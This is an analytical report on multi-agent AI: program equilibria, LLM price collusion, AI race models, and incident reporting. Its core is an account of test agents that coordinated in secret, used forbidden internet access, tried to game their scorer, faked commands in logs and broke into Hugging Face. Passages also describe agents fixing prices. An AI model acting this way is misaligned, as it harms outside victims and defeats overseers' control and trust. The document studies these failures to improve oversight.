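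CliqueBot is fragile because it compares programs as text. One extra space makes two programs different, so two firms that independently wrote the same rule would defect unless they had agreed on the exact code in advance. Reading code also doesn't rule out bad outcomes, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs that compare code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself (summarised in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). Some of these outcomes harm outsiders. For example, two sellers could overcharge buyers by each submitting a program that charges the monopoly price if the other's code is identical and sells at cost if it is not.

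Sturdier programs examine what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, DupocBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof below a set length, and otherwise defects. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

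Another program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. The rest of the time it simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's simulated move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but with ε at 5% the chain averages 20 runs before one of them cooperates without simulating. Every earlier run then copies that move. A player who always defects against this program gets a payoff of 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, so cooperating is better.

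The players don't have to choose the same method. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that a simulating program and a proof-searching one can cooperate in equilibrium. Larger groups are harder because if each program simulates two others, every simulation starts almost two more on average, and the number of simulations grows exponentially.

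These programs also have trouble with code that an opponent has written to be hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

### Language models as readers

Language models can read code without a formal proof, which makes such games more practical. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models read 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the names of the strategies hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

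Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped. The agents told to avoid deception and exploitation lost a moderate amount to the other two kinds. The deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents.

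Letting agents read each other's code did not ensure that cooperation would prevail in the long run. In a simulation where the more successful types became more common, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the agents that maximised their own payoff took over completely. All the agents could read code, so the experiment does not show how much this ability contributed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents can also sustain cooperation without reading code, by copying each other's last move.

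Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary language. One player read the other's strategy, then either shared 60 units equally or took them all. Claude Opus 4.6 made this choice by reading both strategies and applying the first player's. Among nine strategies, the most successful shared only with those that would share with it. Eight of the nine, including its own copy, shared with it. The strategy that always took everything finished last. Only the strategy that always shared, which finished second to last, shared with it.

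The payoffs favoured cooperation, because a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. The design also guaranteed honesty, because the same document that others read determined what the player did. A real company could publish one strategy and run another, so rivals need some assurance that its agent will follow the published plan before they rely on it.

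Agents may respond to much less information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling agents how similar their decision-making is, as a percentage calculated from their answers to a benchmark, can lead them to cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues studied the effect of partial information with simpler programs. Each program received probabilities for which program its opponent was running. The more accurately these probabilities identified the opponent, the more cooperation the programs could sustain in equilibrium, and the more cooperation survived simulated evolution. Duclaux and colleagues warn that information about each other can also help agents cooperate in harmful ways, such as when an agent assigned to report another's misconduct stays silent.

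### How visible prices help sellers collude

Sellers who want to keep prices high face a similar dilemma, because each can gain by undercutting the rest. An agreement can last if the others notice a price cut soon enough and respond with a price war.

Suppose $n$ sellers of the same product share the monopoly profit equally. One of them cuts its price slightly and takes the whole profit until the others notice $L$ months later, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a profit next month is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the same profit now, cutting the price does not pay as long as

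$$\delta^L \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With a monthly discount factor $\delta$ of 0.9, two sellers can sustain high prices if they notice a price cut within six months, but five sellers must notice it within two months. Secret discounts therefore protect buyers. Publishing prices shortens $L$, the delay before sellers notice a cut, and so makes high prices easier to maintain.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple pricing programs can learn to collude without being told to and without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn. After long training, they kept prices above the competitive level. They punished a price cut with low prices of their own, and the punishment faded over several rounds.

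The demand formula in that study shows what the programs stood to gain and lose. Two sellers each pay 1 for a product. If they compete, they charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3 each per round. If they price like a monopolist, they charge about 1.92 and earn 33.7. A seller that then cuts its price to 1.66 earns 41.2 per round until its rival reacts. If the rival reacts after one round, the seller has gained about 7.5 but loses about 11.4 in each round of normal competition that follows, so one round of punishment is enough to make the cut unprofitable.

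Long training made such programs impractical for many businesses. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could do the same without that training. They put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that its competitor was also an AI.

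The agents soon charged more than competing sellers would. How much more depended on seemingly harmless details of their instructions. One version told agents not to take actions that undermine profitability, while another reminded them that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but prices were higher under the first, with total profits close to those of a monopoly. Each version had 21 runs. The main findings also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

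Fish and colleagues found evidence that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and resumed the run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. On average, agents also answered price cuts with cuts and price increases with increases, as the theory of punishment predicts. But every agent could see its rival's prices, so the experiment does not show how much lower prices would have been if rivals' prices had been hidden.

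In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied agents' access to data. Similar agents based on open-source language models raised prices 22% above the competitive level, but agents with unequal access to data raised them only 7%. Unequal patience reduced the increase to 10%. Adding more sellers also broke up collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because one seller led and the other followed.

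In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had three to eight Claude agents sell products that cost all of them the same, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they immediately discussed coordination. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

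The agreed price floors are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical products and costs would also charge the same price if competition had driven it down to cost. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how far the matched price was above cost, which Anthropic's account does not give. The account does show that agents can still coordinate after a private channel is closed if they can all read and post on the same board.

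### Three governments that published prices

Governments have published sellers' prices in order to help buyers, which provides evidence from real markets. Three cases had quite different results:

| | Danish concrete, 1993 | Chilean petrol, 2012 | German fuel, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Invoice prices from 18 production sites, usually three months late | Prices at every station, within 15 minutes of a change | Prices at every station, in real time |
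| Who could use it | Mainly sellers, who learned rivals' secret discounts | Sellers, and drivers who searched for prices | Mainly drivers, because large sellers already tracked rivals |
| Comparison | Other price indices and costs | Regions that joined at different times | French fuel stations |
| Average effect | Prices rose 15–20% within a year | Margins rose 9% | Petrol fell 2.7% and diesel 1.8% |

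The sizes of the effects cannot be compared directly, because a 9% increase in a station's margin amounts to a much smaller percentage of the pump price.

Danish concrete producers published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging more than a quarter of the list price. In October 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish what selected firms actually charged for two grades of concrete, hoping that builders would shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that prices rose instead, while general inflation was 1–2% a year. Firms' prices also converged, at least locally.

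Albaek and colleagues looked for other explanations for the price increase. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, producers had made over 50% more concrete while using only about 41% of their capacity, so a shortage is unlikely. Wages and energy prices hardly changed. Concrete prices also rose most around Aarhus, where the published prices covered almost all the local competitors, and less in Copenhagen, where they covered only half the sites.

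This evidence is persuasive but incomplete. The published series began only in January 1994, so it does not show how prices were moving before the authority intervened. The authority gave up at the end of 1996, noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

Chile offers a better comparison because it introduced its petrol price website region by region between March and July 2012. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used these staggered dates to separate the website's effect from other changes. He also had data on where people searched for prices on a smartphone app. Margins rose least, and sometimes fell, in the areas where people searched most. These areas tended to be richer, so the policy cost poorer drivers more.

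Germany has required all fuel stations to report price changes to a central database since September 2013, and apps pass the information on to drivers. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones before and after the requirement took effect. Its effect was strongest in the first five months and then settled at 1–2%. Local radio reports about cheap fuel could strengthen the effect.

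The big German fuel companies had little to learn from the database because they already made their stations check local competitors' prices several times a day. Drivers knew less, especially those buying petrol. Diesel drivers travel about twice as far as petrol drivers, so they had more reason to look for low prices. Montag and colleagues argue that this is why publishing prices changed diesel prices less than petrol prices.

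Their theoretical model gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose every buyer would pay up to 1, the product costs nothing to make, and sellers already know one another's prices but do not collude. If a share $\varphi$ of buyers know all the prices, the average price paid is $1 - \varphi$. A new app that informs half of the uninformed buyers lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.3 in a market where 40% were already informed, but only from 0.2 to 0.1 where 80% were. But if the sellers all agree to charge 1, knowing every price doesn't help a buyer.

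Publication is therefore most likely to help where sellers already know one another's prices and buyers do not. It is most dangerous where it reveals secret discounts to rival sellers and few buyers will act on the information. Denmark's three-month lag shows that delaying publication is not a sufficient safeguard. Good results in the first year may not last. Luco cites a study of petrol stations in Perth, Australia, which had to announce the next day's prices to the authorities. The stations took twelve years to learn to use these announcements to coordinate.

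AI could change how price disclosure affects both buyers and sellers. If buyers have agents that check every price, more of them will be informed. But sellers' agents can also react to every price, and in experiments they learn to keep prices high much faster than the stations in Perth did. Germany's database was already running when petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software in 2017 and margins rose in markets with two stations. This does not prove that the database helped the software raise margins, but drivers benefited from the database in 2013, when people made more of the pricing decisions.

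Hiding rivals' prices from a seller can weaken competition. After an antitrust case over petrol prices, one company lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices while the others kept theirs. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition then became weaker. A company that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot react to them quickly, so its own high price can become a credible commitment that others follow. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, unequal access to data reduced collusion. A regulator that restricts data sharing would need to check what happens to prices, and may still need to enforce the law against collusion separately.

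### Knowing who is ahead in a race

AI developers also reveal information about their capabilities, for example when they publish benchmark scores. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how such information could affect a race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

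A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1 - e$ if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here $e$ measures enmity between the teams. If $e$ is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and enmity is 1. The trailing team has nothing to lose, so it is willing to give up all its safety to win. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, it can keep a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. More generally, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity $e$, up to a maximum of 1.

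Teams that do not know how capable anyone is, including themselves, cannot tell whether they need to take such a risk. Solving the model for two teams gives these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Capabilities up to 2, enmity 1 | Capabilities up to 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

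Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, but real developers know something about their own systems. When they have that knowledge, learning about rivals can raise the danger, as in the first column, or reduce it, as in the second, so the model does not justify secrecy in every race. Learning about rivals can reduce the danger because a team that sees it is well ahead no longer needs to cut safety in case it has a strong rival.

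Reducing enmity helps more reliably when capabilities are public. If enmity $e$ falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can double its safety level to 0.6. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the full-information version of this model to study a related idea, in which developers promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits. A team then loses less if a rival wins, so it has less reason to take risks.

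The model depends on strong assumptions. It covers a single race with one winner, in which teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other's progress. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the disaster hurts everyone equally. Capabilities may be public, but no team can make its safety conditional on a rival's, unlike the programs that read each other's code, which can cooperate conditionally.

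Later models change some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts many rounds, safety costs money and slows teams down, and the danger falls only on the team that ignores safety. A team therefore has more reason to be careful than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it shares the damage from its rivals' recklessness. In a 2026 model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, all firms again share the danger. Firms see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay, because companies use systems internally before releasing them, so a rival that appears level may already be ahead.

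*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which safety practices are partly visible. Teams divide the market according to their speed, but a team earns nothing if customers discover that it ignored safety. Suppose ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast and saves it no money. Against a safe rival, it would get 60% of the market instead of 50%. If the chance of discovery is $p$, its expected share is $0.6(1 - p)$, so it gains from ignoring safety only when $p$ is less than one in six. More visibility reduces the danger here because it exposes carelessness rather than who is ahead.

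In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that developers might do better to show rivals their safety practices but give detailed capability figures only to a regulator. However, safety practices are much harder to verify than a choice in a game, and a developer that can't verify a rival's practices may assume they are unsafe.

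## Incident reports, shared records and outside audits

A developer can seldom check a rival's safety practices, but a failure exposes some of them. When a failure involves several systems, their owners' disclosures can help investigators reconstruct what happened and work out who contributed. These disclosures can also warn others who run similar systems.

Warning others and establishing fault can conflict. A warning is most useful within hours and doesn't need to identify who was at fault. Establishing fault takes longer, and a company that fears blame has a reason to delay the warning too. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, separates the two tasks into information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, and incident reporting, which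 means formally notifying an authority.

### What a record must contain

Suppose a shop's agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote. The supplier's agent asks a warehouse's agent how much stock is left, receives a figure ten times too low, and warns the shop of a shortage. The shop's agent then buys a year's supply. The shop has a record of the warning and the order, but only the supplier knows where the warning came from, and only the warehouse can find out why the figure was wrong. An outside developer that hosts one of the agents may have the only record of that agent's reasoning.

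To reconstruct the mistake, an investigator needs at least the following for each agent:

- which agent it was, including the model, its version and the particular copy
- whom it was acting for, and its instructions
- what information it saw, and where that came from
- what it did, and when
- what it passed on, and to which agents

The parties also need a way to match their records, such as a transaction number attached to every message. Reid and colleagues consider agent identity standards part of the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

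*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a standard report for near-misses. It would cover an agent's assignment and tools, its unauthorised actions, any effect on third parties, and how the operator detected and contained the problem. The list omits messages from other agents. In the example, the report would show that the shop's agent bought too much, but not that a warehouse's agent had prompted the purchase.

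### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to use a particular flaw to retrieve a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant each agent to work alone, but the agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. Hundreds of them then joined an attack that compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

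Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board; on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's responders |
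| July 5–7 | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package service, shut it down, reported the flaw to its maker and resumed cyber tests | OpenAI and the service's maker |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected an intruder that week |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system | The public |
| July 20 | The two companies compared evidence and connected their investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
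| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| August 5 | OpenAI researchers described the agents' cooperation at a security conference | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports | The public |

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI found the connection on July 20, when it discovered Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with a third company. It then contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

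Neither company could have completed the account alone. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's records could not show the agents' assignments or their messages to one another. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes, without knowing that the attack came from another company's test.

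Better identification might have shortened the search. If every request from an agent carried a label with its operator's name and contact address, a victim could contact the operator as soon as it noticed something wrong. The operator's network would have to add the label, because an agent could remove one that it added itself. Even that might have failed here, because the agents reached the internet by a route that OpenAI had not intended. The agents also lacked separate identities inside OpenAI. Many research jobs shared credentials for the package service, so its access records alone could not show which agent had done what.

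The early warnings did not reach the people who needed them. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. A duty to report near-misses to the government would have achieved little until staff had reported this one to their own leaders.

A warning might have helped other testers too. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but no resulting harm. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. By then, OpenAI staff had known for weeks that agents in separate runs could improvise ways to communicate. They could have told other testers to look for such messages without revealing technical details that would help an attacker.

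### What the reports established about the agents' interaction

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

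Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because they ask for an attack that the specified flaw does not allow. Agents given these tasks searched for ways to cheat and came across traces of one another. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

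The agents soon divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group, and together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

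Separate records for each agent would be misleading here. They might show an agent damaging its own chances for no apparent reason, when the reason was in another agent's message. It is also unclear whom such an agent was acting for, because OpenAI had set its original task but another agent had assigned the experiment.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags for their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. The disagreement matters for prevention because a tester who thinks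 the agents wanted answers might hide the answers better, which does nothing about agents that already have them.

Some of the evidence about causes was in OpenAI's training records. The company reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, while serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, became much more common. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is beneficial. This explanation is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues could not test it because training was outside the scope of the independent investigation.

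OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, responders received an alert and identified the message board but let the test continue.

### The limits of an invited audit

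OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. It excluded its handling of the incident, its planned fixes and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. It also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions.

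OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that used the board without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, this time selecting agents that had interacted with the board. The final collection covered slightly more than 90% of agent activity on the board during the week in question.

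Three people could not read all this in six days on OpenAI's premises, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an agent's malicious code change without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. A model from another developer would have reduced this risk. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different family of model for the same reason.

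The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent at some point ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors read. But by July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the messages a day later. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

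An operator can reduce this problem by sending its logs to a system that its agents cannot reach. The organisation affected by the agents' actions has its own logs, and comparing Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's connected the two investigations.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to have much more access, so that they can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, a developer could repeat the training with some data removed to see whether the behaviour disappears. Since this takes time, METR suggests that narrower investigations could publish the basic facts first.

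In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside experts as embedded evaluators within the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Unlike an investigator invited after an attack, an embedded evaluator can see warnings like those of May and June before the attack happens. But the evaluator is only as independent as the company's terms allow. The July investigation shows that the most important terms are who sets the scope, who chooses the data and who can delete passages from the report.

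A company's own auditor would also see only that company's part of a shared failure. An auditor at OpenAI in mid-July could have read the message board, but would still have needed Hugging Face's logs to know what the agents had done there. Companies could agree in advance, by contract, to share such logs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop called for stronger contract terms on notifying others of incidents and for common reporting formats.

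### What the rules require

On October 16, 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The three agencies introduced the term "control incident", which *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, describes as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that no one instructed them to take, thereby breaching the operator's task limits or means of oversight. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

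The words "one or more" clearly extend the definition to a group failure like the Hugging Face attack, but attribution is harder. The agencies count an action as instructed if it results from an attacker's manipulation, for example through instructions hidden in a document that the agent reads. Suppose an attacker manipulates one firm's agent, which then asks a second firm's agent to make a payment. The second firm cannot tell from its own records where the request began, so it doesn't know whether it has had a control incident. A workable reporting system would let it file a provisional report without specifying the cause.

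Under the practices, operators should preserve the evidence investigators will need, including the model and the environment in which it ran, and have independent auditors assess their controls. They should also voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

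The practices are not written mainly for victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says that between July and October four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions. About half affected an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing such agents at the time. One Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The co-founder has a commercial interest in companies' fear of such incidents, but delays this long would keep any victim from limiting the damage.

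Two American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law also provides a way for the public to report incidents, which a company in Hugging Face's position could use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a basic deadline of 72 hours.

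Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as a critical safety incident in California is debatable. Most of the law's categories require deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to deceive the test's scorer, but OpenAI could argue that this was no sign of catastrophic risk. A regulator could argue that the exception for tests does not apply, because a test of hacking ability is not designed to elicit a real attack.

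In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and normally within 15 days of learning about it. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) objected that the European Commission's draft guidelines were written for incidents involving a single system and a single event, and gave the pricing software at German petrol stations as a counterexample. They also objected that the draft gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents.

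The Act leaves some room for failures with several causes, because its definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system indirectly leads to. But reporting depends on each provider judging the link between its own system and the harm, which may require other companies' records. If three providers each conclude that their own system worked normally, nobody reports the incident. To address this problem fully, guidelines would have to tell providers to report a suspected contribution even when they cannot identify the other systems involved, and let authorities combine small reports about the same event.

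Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to apply from August 2026. That date probably no longer holds for most purposes, because Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and a later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

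### Whether disclosure reduces harm

Very few large companies publicly mention multi-agent risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Only one of the top 100 acknowledged a risk from interacting agents. The estimated share among the top 1,000 is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 2.8%. Of the top 100, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to link it to a particular risk.

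Saeri and colleagues collected most of the documents in early 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, and their sample leaves out developers that were not publicly listed. The documents may also omit risks that a company manages and mention risks that it does nothing about. Even so, outsiders usually have no published account of how a company handles interacting agents.

Compulsory disclosure has changed companies' behaviour in at least one other field. In a study cited by Saeri and colleagues, British listed companies that had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. Emissions are easier to report than incidents, however, because a company can measure its own and add them up.

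American aviation offers a model for reporting near-misses. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA, an agency with no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The system has produced many specific warnings, but its effect on accidents is hard to isolate because airlines, aircraft and regulation changed over the same decades. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also cannot show how common a problem is.

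Publishing results by name can backfire. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital or surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that providers responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, and that patients' health worsened overall in the short run. An AI developer could similarly test its agents less severely so that it has fewer incidents to report.

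Restaurant hygiene grades show that a disclosure policy's apparent success can fail a closer check. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the result with better data. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, and that illness afterwards fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

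No study appears to have shown that reporting AI incidents reduces them. The federal practices date from October 2026, New York's law is not yet in force, and California's is less than a year old. Counting reports will not show whether incidents have fallen, because the count also depends on the share of incidents that developers detect. If a developer detects and reports 20 of its 100 incidents one year and 30 of its 60 the next, its reports rise by 50% even though its incidents fall by 40%.

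A more informative measure is how often a failure recurs after operators learn of it. On July 5, OpenAI took offline the service that its agents had been using as a message board. On July 8, agents set up a new board on the same kind of service and used that board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face.

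## Allocating a resource that several agents want

Incident reports and shared records can show that agents are competing for the same resource, but not which of them should get it. If the agents decide this by competing, they can use up most of the resource's value.

### What contention costs

Suppose four self-interested agents bid for shares of a resource worth 100. Each agent's share is proportional to its bid, and every agent pays its bid. If agent $i$ bids $b_i$ and the four bids add up to $B$, the agent's net gain is

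$$100\,\frac{b_i}{B} - b_i$$

Each extra unit of bid costs 1 and raises the value of the agent's share by $100(B-b_i)/B^2$. The agent does best to stop where the two are equal:

$$100\,\frac{B-b_i}{B^2} = 1$$

All four agents face the same condition, so they all bid the same amount $b$, and $B = 4b$. The condition becomes $300b/16b^2 = 1$, which gives $b = 18.75$. Each agent gets a quarter of the resource, worth 25, and is left with 6.25 after paying. Together they spend 75 on an equal split that they could have had without paying.

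A promise to bid less would be hard to keep. If all four agents bid 1, each nets 24, but an agent that bids 14.3 while the others still bid 1 takes 83% of the resource and nets about 68. The waste grows with the number of bidders. In total, $n$ identical agents spend $100(n-1)/n$, which is 50 for two agents and 90 for ten.

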